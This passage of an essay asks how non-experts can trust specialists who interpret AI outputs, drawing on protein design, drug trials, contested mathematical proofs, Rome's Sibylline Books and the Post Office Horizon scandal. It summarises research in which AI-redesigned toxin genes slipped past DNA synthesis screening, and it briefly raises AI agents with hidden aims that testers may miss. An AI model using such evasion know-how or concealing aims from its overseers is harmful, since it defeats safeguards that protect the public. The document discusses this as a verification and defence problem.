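| K_D below 1 nM | 42 |
| Has the intended effect on the target | Nobody tested this |

27% of the designs bound, but only 3% bound below 1 nM. Four of those 42 were for targets made of several joined copies, which can make binding look tighter than it is. Shanehsazzadeh says the study's main limitation is that it did not test structure or function.

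A protein that binds its target tightly can still be useless if it attaches to the wrong place. EGFR is a receptor that tells cells to grow when a protein called EGF attaches to it, and a drug may need to block that contact. After an open competition to design EGFR binders, Adaptyv Bio ran a separate neutralisation test, which measured how strongly EGF and EGFR interacted with and without each binder. A binder that stops the interaction completely scores 100%, while one that attaches without reducing it scores 0%. A biologist still has to decide whether blocking EGF is the right goal.

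Patients would also need the new protein to be better than existing treatments. Of the 400 designs tested in that competition's second round, two, including one by Cradle, bound EGFR more tightly than the approved drug cetuximab, according to Cradle's *8x improvement in EGFR binding affinity*.

Designed proteins can also be hard to test in animals. Twist Bioscience tested 36 of Claude's PD-L1 binders on the mouse version of the protein, and two bound it, both weakly. Researchers would therefore learn little about whether the other 34 block PD-L1 by testing them in ordinary mice, however well they work on the human protein. They would need to use another species, or mice that carry the human version.

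### When outsiders can't see the sequences

Another laboratory can repeat these tests only if it has the sequences, and some sequences are too dangerous to publish. Companies that make DNA to order use screening software to flag requests for toxins and other proteins of concern. In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann and colleagues published a study in Science on whether this software recognises such proteins after an AI has redesigned them. The study was the main result of *The Paraphrase Project*.

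Working entirely on computers, the researchers produced 76,080 altered versions of 72 proteins of concern and sent them to four developers of screening software. Before the developers repaired their tools, one tool missed more than 75% of the redesigned genes, according to Science's news story *Made-to-order bioweapons?*. Murphy, Wheeler and Horvitz report in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* that after the repair, the average detection rate was 97% for the variants most likely to work. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is for a single tool and the second is an average over selected variants.

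The researchers used structure predictions to judge which variants were likely to work, so the 97% figure depends on the same kind of AI filter that designers use. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* points out that nobody made the proteins, and that it is unclear whether they would keep their harmful function. Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University told the Science Media Centre that many might be impractical to produce. Making the proteins to test them would itself be dangerous.

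*Science* initially rejected the paper because its description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work, according to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025). The eventual solution was to let an outside body, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), control access to the sensitive data. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, explains the arrangement in Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*. Researchers tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the data for. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether to admit them, and those admitted sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. The material is divided into tiers by hazard, and IBBIS can release it if the risk subsides.

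The case for this arrangement is that it allows some independent checking. A qualified critic can examine the real data, and Microsoft doesn't decide who qualifies. The alternatives were to publish a vague paper that nobody could test or to give the data to everyone, including people who might misuse it. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes tiers for the AI tools as well, matched to each tool's risk, so that less hazardous tools could remain easy to obtain.

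The case against this arrangement is that fewer people can check the work, and a committee chooses them. A researcher who finds a mistake may be unable to publish the evidence for it. Microsoft also funds the programme, though through a permanent endowment, so IBBIS need not keep asking the company for money. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) adds that academic careers reward openness, so researchers may have little reason to do work they can't fully share. Access rules can burden even legitimate users. Michelman (2026), in *New NIH security rules for genomic data sets are slowing research*, describes outside researchers who ran into new security requirements for genetic data, though those rules protect people's privacy.

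Restricting the sequences seems justified, since a published sequence can't be withdrawn. But the public then has to trust the committee to choose who checks the results, and if it turned away critics, the public would hear only from the people it had admitted. IBBIS could reduce that risk by publishing how many applications it refuses and why, and by letting admitted researchers announce whether they confirmed the results. Researchers without access can test part of the claim by redesigning harmless proteins and measuring whether they still work.

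### What a clinical trial can settle

A clinical trial lets people learn whether a medicine works without understanding its design. Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. The company also used AI to choose the protein the drug acts on. Rentosertib itself is a small molecule, much smaller than a protein.

An earlier trial was encouraging but small. AJMC reports that 17 of the 71 patients received a placebo and the other 54 received the drug in one of three dosing schedules. Among the 18 who took 60 mg once a day, the amount of air they could force out after a deep breath rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in 12 weeks, according to Insilico Medicine (2026). In a group that small, a few unusual cases could have shifted the average a lot.

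Insilico Medicine dosed the first patient in its Phase 3 trial in September 2026. It plans to follow 320 patients for 52 weeks (Clinical Research News, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, 2026). The trial assigns patients at random to the drug or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors know which they are getting. The two groups should therefore be alike in everything except the drug. If the treated group's lungs do clearly better, the drug is the likely cause, whether or not anyone can explain how the AI found it. Outsiders still have to trust the staff to run the trial honestly and the statisticians to analyse it properly, but they don't need anyone to interpret the molecule.

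This assurance takes years. Insilico's head, Alex Zhavoronkov, said the company's fastest projects had taken 9 to 18 months to reach a drug candidate, but that afterwards "you're moving with the speed of traffic". Each patient's 52 weeks start only when that patient joins the trial. If the trial enrolled 20 patients a month, a made-up but plausible rate, it would need 16 months to fill and 28 months to finish. In the company's September announcement, the lead investigator expected approval to take three to four years if all goes well.

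A trial of this size can also miss rare harms. Suppose the drug seriously injures one patient in 1,000. Even if all 320 patients took it, the chance of seeing at least one such injury would be 1 − 0.999³²⁰, or about 27%. Regulators have to keep watching for harms after approval, when many more people take the drug.

No one could run a clinical trial for each of Claude's 354 binders, so specialists have to choose the few worth developing. A regulator then has to decide whether a chosen binder is safe enough to give to the first volunteer. The only evidence at that point comes from laboratory and animal tests, which the regulator needs specialists to interpret.

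## What happened when experts interpreted outputs for the public before AI?

Governments have long relied on specialists to interpret texts for them. The Roman Senate had the Sibylline Books, a collection of oracles in Greek verse that only a college of fifteen priests could consult. When something alarming happened, the Senate told the priests to look in the Books, and they reported which verses applied. Nobody else could check whether those verses were in the Books, or whether the priests had passed over others.

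In 56 BC, Roman politicians were debating whether to send an army to restore Ptolemy XII, the exiled king of Egypt. After lightning struck a statue of Jupiter, the priests found a verse in the Sibylline Books advising Rome to offer an Egyptian king friendship but no great force. Cassius Dio says in book 39 of his *Roman History* that people were amazed at how well the verse fitted the situation. The priests could not lawfully publish a verse without the Senate's consent, but Gaius Cato, a tribune who opposed the king's return, brought them before a crowd and made them read it out. The public then knew what the verse said but had only the priests' word that it came from the Books. In a letter that January, Cicero treated the religious objection as a pretext. A Roman governor still used an army to restore the king the next year.

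By 44 BC, a false rumour about the priests was enough to cause alarm. In book 2 of *On Divination*, Cicero recalls that people believed one of them would tell the Senate to give the title of king to Julius Caesar, who already ruled like one. Cicero complained that whoever wrote the verses had left out names and dates, so that they would seem to fit whatever happened.

The Romans had no way to find out whether their interpreters were right. Mathematicians do, though it can take them decades.

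### The four-colour theorem

The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a mistake, even though it was short enough for any of them to read.

The proof that Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced at the University of Illinois in 1976 was far longer. It starts by supposing that some maps need five colours and taking the smallest one. Appel and Haken listed well over a thousand small arrangements of countries and argued, mostly by hand, that this map would have to contain at least one of them. A computer then showed that, whichever arrangement the map contains, you can shrink the map, colour the smaller version with four colours, and turn that colouring into one for the original. The smallest map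 that needs five colours would therefore need only four, so it can't exist. The computer work took more than 1,000 hours.

The best-known mistake in Appel and Haken's computer-assisted proof of the four color theorem was in the part done by hand, although many mathematicians distrusted the computer. Ulrich Schmidt, a student in Aachen, found the mistake when he checked about 40% of that part for his 1981 thesis. Appel and Haken fixed it and published their corrected account as a 741-page book in 1989.

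In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to verify Appel and Haken's proof, gave up, and wrote their own along the same lines, with 633 arrangements and new programs. This was better evidence than another reading of the original, because a slip in Appel and Haken's list or code could not affect the new proof. In 2005 Georges Gonthier of Microsoft Research announced a formal proof in Coq, a proof assistant older than Lean. It covered the computation as well as the argument, so people no longer had to trust anyone's special-purpose programs. It also confirmed the result that everyone else had accepted on the specialists' word for 29 years.

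### Ninety-nine per cent certain

The Kepler conjecture, which dates from 1611, says that no arrangement of equal-sized balls fills a larger share of space than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74%. In 1998 Thomas Hales, with his student Samuel Ferguson, completed a proof with roughly 300 pages of text and 3 gigabytes of programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading mathematics journal, gave it to twelve referees.

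After several years, the head of the panel, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that the referees were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. An editor told Hales that the referees never would, because they had run out of energy. The journal published the written part of the proof in 2005.

The referees were unusually candid about what they had not checked. But their 99% figure expressed only their confidence, and nobody had a record of similar proofs from which to calculate how often such confidence is justified. Someone who saw only that the *Annals* had published the proof would not have known that the referees had any remaining doubt.

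In 2003 Hales started a project to make the referees unnecessary by writing the whole proof in a form that proof assistants could check. He estimated that it would take twenty years, but he finished in August 2014, and the resulting paper lists 21 co-authors. During the project, he and several colleagues published corrections to the original text, none of which overturned the result. Hales had an obvious interest in the outcome, but this mattered much less than it would have for a referee, because the proof assistants checked whether each step was valid.

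In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) lists the four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture among the theorems mathematicians have formalised. He writes that he values mathematics for its consistency and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization".

### A theorem in Kyoto

The abc conjecture is about equations a + b = c in which the three whole numbers share no prime factor. It compares c with the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. For 5 + 16 = 21, the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 7, and their product, 210, is much larger than 21. For 5 + 27 = 32, they are 2, 3 and 5, and their product, 30, is smaller than 32. The product is rarely smaller than c. Quanta Magazine's *Titans of Mathematics Clash Over Epic Proof of ABC Conjecture* (2018) counts only seven such cases among the 3,044 equations with a and b between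 1 and 100. The conjecture says that, for any exponent bigger than 1, c exceeds the product raised to that exponent in only finitely many cases.

In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four papers on what he called inter-universal Teichmüller theory, or IUT, in which he claimed to prove the abc conjecture. They ran to more than 500 pages and relied on about 500 pages of his earlier work. The proof used no computer, and anyone could download it, but very few people could read it. Definitions went on for pages, and the proofs of long theorems were often little more than a statement that the result followed from the definitions.

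A few people did say they understood the proof. In 2018 Ivan Fesenko, a mathematician at Nottingham, estimated that between 12 and 18 people had studied it in depth and believed it. But Brian Conrad of Stanford had remarked in December 2017 that only people in Mochizuki's circle had vouched for it. When mathematicians met in Oxford in 2015 to learn the theory, several of Mochizuki's close associates had little success explaining its main ideas.

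After Conrad wrote about the meeting, three mathematicians emailed him unprompted. All three had followed the papers up to the proof of Corollary 3.12 and got stuck there. Even an outsider who knew none of the mathematics could have taken this as a sign of a specific difficulty in that proof, because readers would presumably have given up in different places if the papers were only long and strange.

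One of the three was Peter Scholze, who had read the papers soon after they appeared and thought the proof was flawed. He mostly kept this to himself for five years because he assumed others would either find what he had missed or reach the same conclusion. In late 2017 a rumour spread that the papers had been accepted by a journal whose editor-in-chief was Mochizuki. The journal denied the rumour, but by then Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago had complained that abc was "a theorem in Kyoto but a conjecture everywhere else". Scholze then said publicly where in the proof he had been unable to follow the reasoning.

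### The missing factor

In March 2018 Scholze and Jakob Stix, an expert in Mochizuki's area, spent a week in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. Scholze and Stix concluded in *Why abc is still a conjecture* (2018) that there was no proof, and traced the problem to a single factor.

Mochizuki's method attaches two quantities to each equation. Roughly speaking, Q grows with the size of a, b and c, while D depends on the primes involved, so a proof has to show that Q can't be too large compared with D. The argument picks a prime number ℓ and averages over the whole numbers j from 1 to (ℓ − 1)/2. The real proof uses a large ℓ, but ℓ = 5 keeps the arithmetic short. Then j is 1 or 2, the average of j is 1.5, and the average of j² is 2.5. Corollary 3.12 leads approximately to this inequality:

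−Q/10 ≤ 1.5 D − 2.5 × Q/10

This rearranges to Q ≤ 10 D, which is the kind of limit that the conjecture needs. But Scholze and Stix argue that Mochizuki's reasoning supports only a version in which the factor j² is missing:

−Q/10 ≤ 1.5 D − Q/10

Here Q cancels out and leaves 0 ≤ D, which gives no information about a, b or c. Mochizuki compares measurements made in several copies of the real numbers, which are arranged in a circle and may each have their own scale. According to Scholze and Stix, the factor j² disappears once the scales agree all the way around the circle.

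Scholze and Stix reached this result by drastically simplifying the theory, as they acknowledged, partly by treating identical copies of an object as the same object. Mochizuki replied that this was their mistake, because his argument depends on keeping the copies distinct. Scholze and Stix said that in a week of discussion he had been unable to convince them that the distinction was necessary. So most of the dispute was about whether a simplification was legitimate, and only people who already understood the theory could judge that.

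The journal accepted the papers in 2020. Kyoto Shimbun (2020) reported that Masaki Kashiwara and Akio Tamagawa had led a special committee that excluded Mochizuki. *Two PRIMS special issues to be published in 2021* (Damialis, 2020) explains that both were professors at Mochizuki's institute, which also runs the journal. Excluding Mochizuki was the normal way to handle the conflict of interest, but it left the decision with his colleagues. Scientific American's *Mathematical Proof That Rocked Number Theory Will Be Published* noted that some experts still thought the flaw was fatal.

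The editors could have made their acceptance more persuasive by explaining why they rejected the objection. Peter Woit, who writes a mathematics and physics blog at Columbia University, heard that they had no plans to do so, according to *Why the Szpiro Conjecture is Still a Conjecture*. Outsiders therefore didn't learn what had convinced the committee.

Joshi (2025) later took a third position in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*. He argues that the objection is false, that Mochizuki's proof is nevertheless incomplete, and that his own work supplies a sound version of the theory. Mochizuki and Scholze both disagree with him.

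### Can Lean settle the abc dispute?

In 2026 two overlapping groups were trying to write the disputed step in Lean. One is Project LANA, which Fumiharu Kato leads at ZEN University, an online university in Japan. It started preparing in 2023 and kept its existence secret until 31 March 2026.

Kato chose a team that people on either side might believe. Two core members, Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz, had led the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which formalised a difficult proof by Scholze. Scholze himself had asked the Lean community whether it could check that proof (Quanta Magazine, 2021). Hoshi, who had sat beside Mochizuki in the 2018 discussions, joined LANA in 2024 to explain the theory to the others. According to ZEN Mathematics Center's *For the LANA Project Announcement* (2026), Commelin had insisted that Lean users take on the proof only together with Japanese experts in IUT.

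The team could not just give the papers to a computer to check, because somebody has to understand an argument before writing it in Lean. The members spent more than a year on this, with intensive meetings in Japan, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States. They kept getting stuck at the same point. Topaz said that by March they could describe it precisely enough to state it in Lean, but they couldn't get past it. Hoshi regretted that many members still felt there was an "insurmountable wall" between Theorem 3.11 of the third paper and Corollary 3.12.

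In an interim report published on 17 July, the project said that the papers do not clearly explain why two calculations of the same kind of volume must agree. The project still suspends judgement on whether Mochizuki has proved the conjecture, according to ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026). The members have not decided whether the proof has a gap or they do not yet understand it.

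Woit (2026) saw no reason for such caution and concluded in *Various and Sundry* that the journal had published a proof with a gap, just where Scholze and Stix had said there was one, and that the refereeing had failed. A reader of his blog, Wolfgang Keller, disagreed in part and quoted the report. LANA accepts that Scholze and Stix's simplified version of the argument fails, and that any repair would introduce a factor too large for the conjecture. But it says Mochizuki's argument does not have to take that form and depends instead on a compatibility condition that is "not manifestly false" and that LANA cannot prove.

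The report therefore weakens Scholze and Stix's claim that the strategy can't work. It does little to support Mochizuki's claim that the proof is complete, because a team that included one of his closest collaborators couldn't find the missing argument in almost two years. The second point matters more to anyone who wants to know whether the 2021 papers prove the conjecture.

Mochizuki leads the other group, which also includes Hoshi. *On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026) sets out five stages, the first of which is the step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12. In April his group was still early in that stage. He wrote that its Lean code already recorded the logic of the final portion in a form nobody could deny, but was still "skeletal" and would not be ready for the public for some time. He sees Lean chiefly as a means of communication, because he considers the logic simple and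 thinks the real obstacle is that other mathematicians refuse to believe it is so simple. Code that nobody else can run does not help with that, so outsiders still have to rely on his group's word, as they have since 2012.

Lean may never settle this dispute, as Timothy Chow explains in a comment under *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)*, another post on Woit's blog. If Mochizuki's proof is correct, someone who understands it and knows Lean can formalise it, which would end the argument. If it is wrong, Mochizuki can always blame the failure on the people who tried to formalise it. Only a disproof of the abc conjecture could formally refute him, and hardly anyone expects one. Chow also doubted that anyone on Mochizuki's side wanted a formal proof. He was wrong, because Hoshi had by then joined LANA, which was still secret.

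A different proof may soon settle the abc conjecture. On 7 December 2026 Levent Alpöge, who had published the proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, announced that he, a colleague and Claude had proved abc and many other famous conjectures. Haberler's *Anthropic matematikçisi Levent Alpöge, Claude'la abc sanısını çözdüklerini iddia etti* (2026) reported that he had shared 41 Lean files. Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026) reported that the files contained only the formal statements, with the placeholder "sorry" where each proof should be. Alpöge said the proofs would be out soon. Lean can then check them within days, but that would not show whether Mochizuki's papers also contain a proof.

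### Horizon and the courts

In 1999, the British Post Office began introducing Horizon, an accounting system, in its branches. The supplier was ICL, which later took the name of its parent company, Fujitsu. Most branches belonged to subpostmasters, self-employed people who ran them under contract and had to cover any losses for which they were responsible. If Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office usually demanded that the subpostmaster cover it. The Post Office could also prosecute people itself, without going through the police.

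Subpostmasters could see their own branches' transactions in Horizon, but not the system's code, its list of known errors or the records of Fujitsu's changes. Courts therefore heard about Horizon's reliability mainly from the Post Office and from engineers at Fujitsu, which had built the system.

A change in the law made it harder for defendants to challenge computer records. Until 2000, criminal courts in England and Wales could use a computer record only if the party relying on it showed that the computer had been working properly. In 1997, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended dropping this rule. It argued that such proof was becoming impractical for complex systems, and that most computer errors were either obvious or caused by bad data entry. Parliament repealed the rule, and the courts went back to presuming that a machine was working properly unless there was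 evidence that it wasn't.

The presumption that a machine works is reasonable for a wristwatch or a speedometer. With Horizon, it put defendants in a circular position. They had to produce evidence of a fault before anyone had to prove that the system worked, but the evidence was in Fujitsu's records, and it was hard to ask for the right records without already knowing about the fault.

Seema Misra, who ran a branch in West Byfleet, Surrey, went on trial in 2010 for stealing about £74,000. Her expert witness suggested ways Horizon might have produced the shortfall, but had little of the data he needed to test them. Gareth Jenkins, a senior Fujitsu engineer, was the main witness for the system. The jury convicted her, and she was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

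Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon, about 700 of them in prosecutions that the Post Office itself brought between 1999 and 2015. Others lost money in civil cases. Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Bridlington, disputed a debt of about £25,000 without a lawyer. The judge found for the Post Office in 2007 after hearing from another Fujitsu engineer, and the Post Office's legal costs of £321,000 bankrupted Castleton.

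By 2013, the Post Office had good reason to doubt its main witness, Jenkins. That July, accountants it had hired to review Horizon disclosed bugs in the system that Jenkins had told them about. Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, then wrote that Jenkins had failed to tell the courts about bugs he knew of and had breached his duty as an expert witness. The Post Office stopped using Jenkins as a witness, but the people it had already convicted did not learn of Clarke's advice until 2020. Jenkins told the public inquiry in 2024 that nobody had properly explained an expert witness's duties to him.

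The faults came out fully only when an expert working for the Post Office's opponents could read the records. Alan Bates, a former subpostmaster, led 555 claimants who sued the Post Office, and the court gave their expert access to Fujitsu's log of known errors and thousands of its support records. A former Fujitsu engineer also testified that staff could change branch accounts remotely. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser examined 29 alleged bugs, errors and defects and found that many had been capable of causing errors in branch accounts. He ruled that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust", and that Fujitsu could alter accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge.

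The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing hundreds more. Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the public inquiry, published the first volume of its report in July 2025. He found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the affair, and that some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original Horizon could produce errors. He left the detailed question of who was to blame to a later volume.

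Reform of the presumption has gone more slowly. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether and how to change it. It is hard to write a rule that would have exposed Horizon without requiring an expert in every case that involves a text message or a photograph, so the ministry proposed leaving such everyday records out. In 2021 a group of lawyers and computer scientists had suggested that anyone relying on a computer's output should first disclose the computer's known errors and who could alter its data. That person would have to prove the computer was reliable only if the disclosure gave grounds for doubt. The same rule could apply to evidence that an AI produces, although an AI company may not have a list of its model's errors to disclose.

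### Who could look, and who employed them

| Case | Could outsiders see the output? | Could a rival group check it? | Who employed the main interpreters? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sibylline Books | Only verses that the priests released | No | They were priests of the Roman state |
| Four-colour theorem | Yes | Yes, after years of work | Universities |
| Kepler conjecture | Yes | The referees could check only part, and proof assistants later checked it all | Universities |
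| Mochizuki's proof | Yes | Yes, but the two sides disagree about the result | Mostly Mochizuki's own institute |
| Horizon | No | Only after the court ordered disclosure | Fujitsu, which had supplied the system |

These cases show how a mistake can survive and how long it can take to find, but we can't use them to estimate how often interpreters mislead people. They are famous because something went wrong or the argument lasted for years, and people rarely write histories of accounting systems that work correctly.

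In the Horizon case, secrecy was enough to explain the delay. Fujitsu's records contained much of the evidence, and the claimants' expert could use it once he had access. Without those records, even a subpostmaster with a good lawyer and expert could do little. Publishing them in 2000 might have prevented many of the convictions.

Mochizuki's papers were public from the start, but openness alone did not help much. The few people able to judge them had to set aside their own work for months. Scholze found the weak point early but waited five years before saying so in public. Until then, outsiders could see that most experts were unconvinced, but not that several had stopped at the same point in the papers.

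Who employed the interpreters also mattered, though less than one might expect. Hales checked his own proof, but he produced a formal version that others could run. Hoshi, who works at Mochizuki's institute, admitted in public that he had failed to convince his colleagues. Fujitsu's engineers worked for a company that stood to lose if the courts doubted Horizon, and for most of those years nobody outside the company could test what they said.

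## How can someone who cannot check decide which specialist to believe?

In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix disputed Shinichi Mochizuki's claim to have proved the abc conjecture. Most people who read about the dispute could not follow the mathematics, but they could still ask who had answered whose objections, who agreed with whom, who stood to gain and who had been right before. These questions help, but the answers are easy to misread, especially when many people seem to agree.

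Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls this the novice/2-expert problem. A novice hears two supposed experts contradict each other and has to decide which to trust without becoming an expert first. Goldman compares the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses. The juror did not see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. He therefore thinks Hardwig went too far in calling a layperson's trust blind, and he proposes five kinds of evidence that a novice might use:

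- the arguments that the experts offer
- agreement by other experts
- appraisals by people who judge experts, including degrees and other credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

### Judging the experts instead of the output

An expert's argument consists mostly of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, which only insiders can judge. A novice can still watch the debate. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never manages a reply, that is some evidence that the first knows more. Quick, smooth answers are weaker evidence because debaters and coached witnesses learn to give them, and weaker still now that a specialist can get a fluent reply to any objection from a language model within minutes. The debate did not help novices much in the abc dispute, since each side had an answer to the other.

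According to Goldman, credentials are another form of agreement, because examiners pass candidates who have mastered what the examiners consider fundamental. A credential often covers the wrong skill for checking an AI's output. For example, a professor of number theory may never have used Lean and may not know that its natural numbers include zero.

Official panels can mislead too. Fabricius (2021) wrote on the Lean community's forum that an expert committee in India had reviewed a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis for a year and found it correct. Fifteen minutes later another member, Patrick Massot, replied that, as he understood it, an error in the proof had been well known for years. A novice who had heard only about the committee would have had no reason to doubt the proof.

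An expert's interests are often the easiest thing for a novice to discover. If one expert has a reason to lie and the other has none, the novice can reasonably favour the second. Novices find it much harder to allow for a bias that a whole field shares, such as overstating its evidence to attract funding. Everyone who knows Lean well has some stake in its reputation, so an outsider can't find a wholly disinterested Lean expert. But sometimes an expert's interest makes a verdict more convincing. Kevin Buzzard held a grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem himself, so he had little to gain by confirming that Anthropic's AI had done it first.

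Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. He argues that novices can later check some answers that they couldn't judge when an expert gave them. In 2001 only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the city that day will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who keeps getting such answers right must know something that other people don't. Novices can then give some credit to people this expert has trained or recommends.

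How soon a specialist's judgement can be shown to be right or wrong depends on the output. A biologist who picks twenty AI-designed proteins as likely binders can be scored as soon as a laboratory has tested them. An engineer who approves AI-written code may be wrong for years before an attacker finds the flaw. Mathematicians accepted Kempe's mistaken proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years. Goldman points out that a juror cannot look up a witness's record, but a company board could ask a code reviewer which systems they approved in the past and what later went wrong with them.

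### How much should agreement count?

Suppose a regulator starts out thinking that a claim is as likely to be true as false, which means odds of 1 to 1. A specialist who is right nine times in ten says it is true. Such a specialist is nine times as likely to say so if the claim is true as if it is false, so the odds become 9 to 1, or 90%. If two more specialists, equally reliable, reach the same verdict independently, each of them multiplies the odds by nine again:

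1 × 9 × 9 × 9 = 729, so the odds are 729 to 1, or 99.9%

But suppose the second and third specialists merely repeat what the first one said. They would have done so whether the first was right or wrong, so each multiplies the odds by one:

1 × 9 × 1 × 1 = 9, so the odds are 9 to 1, or 90%

Goldman proves a more general version. Once expert A has endorsed a claim, an endorsement from expert B multiplies the odds by

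P(B endorses it, given that A did and it is true) / P(B endorses it, given that A did and it is false)

If B endorses A's conclusions 80% of the time whether or not they are true, the ratio is 0.8/0.8, or 1. B's support then adds nothing, even though B sometimes disagrees with A. Goldman calls someone like this a non-discriminating reflector. But B can be useful without repeating all of A's work. Suppose B reads A's reasoning critically and endorses 95% of A's true conclusions but only 40% of the false ones. B's endorsement then multiplies the odds that A's conclusion is true by about 2.4, which raises the probability from 90% to about 96%.

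Outsiders rarely know whether experts worked separately. Suppose there is some chance that all three specialists took their verdict from one source, which is itself right nine times in ten, and that otherwise they judged independently. The result depends heavily on that chance:

| Chance that all three relied on one source | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 729 to 1 | 99.9% |
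| 10% | 68 to 1 | 98.6% |
| 50% | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 100% | 9 to 1 | 90% |

A 10% chance that the specialists relied on a common source cuts the odds that they are right from 729 to 1 to 68 to 1. Adding more specialists can't make up for this, because with the same 10% chance, even a hundred who all agreed would leave the odds at about 9 to 1, no better than one specialist alone. A hundred people who each make a mistake one time in ten would almost never all agree if they had worked separately, so their agreement suggests that they copied.

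Experts who learned a method from the same teacher are likely to share the teacher's mistakes. The people who vouched for Mochizuki's proof came from his own circle, so an outsider had little reason to treat their judgments as independent. The three readers all got stuck at the same corollary, and their agreement was probably better evidence because there was no sign that they had discussed the proof with each other.

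Colleagues at one company may work separately but have the same reason to keep quiet about a flaw. An outsider should therefore give less combined weight to the two Anthropic mathematicians who examined Claude's August theorem than to two people from different institutions.

Reviewers who use the same AI tool may not realise that their reviews aren't independent. If three engineers ask the same model to look for security holes in a program, and it misses one, all three may report that the program is safe. Using several models helps, and Torres says the readers who reported problems in Alessandro Masullo's draft did so. But companies train their models on much of the same text, so even different models may miss the same mistake.

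On this reasoning, a small group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent. A novice who doesn't know how reliable or independent the specialists are can't settle a dispute by counting how many are on each side.

### Fields with no outside test

The calculation also assumes that the novice has already found some real specialists and knows roughly how often they are right. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, asks what happens when outsiders can't establish this. He calls a field "obvious" if ordinary adults can judge its results. A mechanic's customers can tell whether their cars start, and anyone can see that planes rarely crash. A field is "subtle" if only insiders can tell good work from bad.

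A subtle field may have a link to an obvious one. Hardly anyone can judge particle physics, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see that a reactor works. A cognitive island is a subtle field with no such link, so only experts can recognise other experts. Nguyen's most likely examples are morality and art. He also describes "cognitive swamps", such as high finance before the mortgage crash, where outside tests exist but are so hard to use that the field temporarily works like an island.

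Even careful and honest people can go wrong on what Nguyen calls cognitive islands, subjects in which it takes expertise to recognise an expert. Someone whose judgement is slightly off will tend to pick advisers with the same fault, and their advice will make that person's judgement worse. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber.

Nguyen listed number theory as a plausible subtle field, because to his untrained eye a good proof looked just like "mechanically generated garbage". Proof assistants have since given outsiders a way to tell the two apart, at least when the proof is formal. Other claims about AI outputs are harder to test from outside:

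| What the specialist says | What an outsider can observe |
|---|---|
| This formal proof is valid | Whether kernels accept it |
| The formal statement means what people think | Whether it has the simple consequences that it should |
| This theorem is important and its ideas are new | Very little until other mathematicians have used it, perhaps years later |
| This designed protein is a good medicine | The results of clinical trials, after several years |
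| This code is safe to use | Crashes and wrong results, but not a security hole that nobody has exploited |
| This AI agent has no hidden aims | Misbehaviour, if the agent acts on such aims and someone notices |

The last claim comes closest to being one where only an expert can tell who the experts are. If an AI company is wrong about how to test an AI for hidden aims, it may well prefer assessors who approve of its tests, and their approval will make it more confident. This can happen even if the company doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

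### What happens when experts must explain themselves

Outsiders who can't test a specialist's judgement often ask for the reasons behind it. Nguyen argues in *Transparency is Surveillance* that this can damage the expertise they want to use. Many of an expert's reasons make sense only to other experts, and some are trained intuitions that nobody can put into words. For example, a paediatrician may see at a glance that a baby is seriously ill. Experts who have to justify everything to outsiders come under pressure to find reasons that outsiders will accept, and this distorts what they say and do.

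The philosopher Onora O'Neill worried that experts would respond by making up reasons for public use. Nguyen thinks the effects can go further, and that experts may avoid any action they can't justify publicly or even adopt the public measure as their own goal. Charity Navigator, which rates charities for donors, long relied on how little each charity spent on running costs. Charities competed for better ratings by hiring too few staff to do their work well. The US State Department rated countries' efforts against sex trafficking by counting arrests and convictions. A country that reduced trafficking by reducing poverty would have fewer traffickers to convict, so its rating would suffer.

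People who review AI outputs could face similar pressure. A board that can't judge a code review may ask how many files the reviewer read and how many faults they found. The reviewer then has an incentive to list twenty trivial faults instead of spending the week on one design decision that seems wrong. If the public judged AI companies by how many of their theorems Lean had accepted, the companies would have a reason to choose theorems that are easy to formalise.

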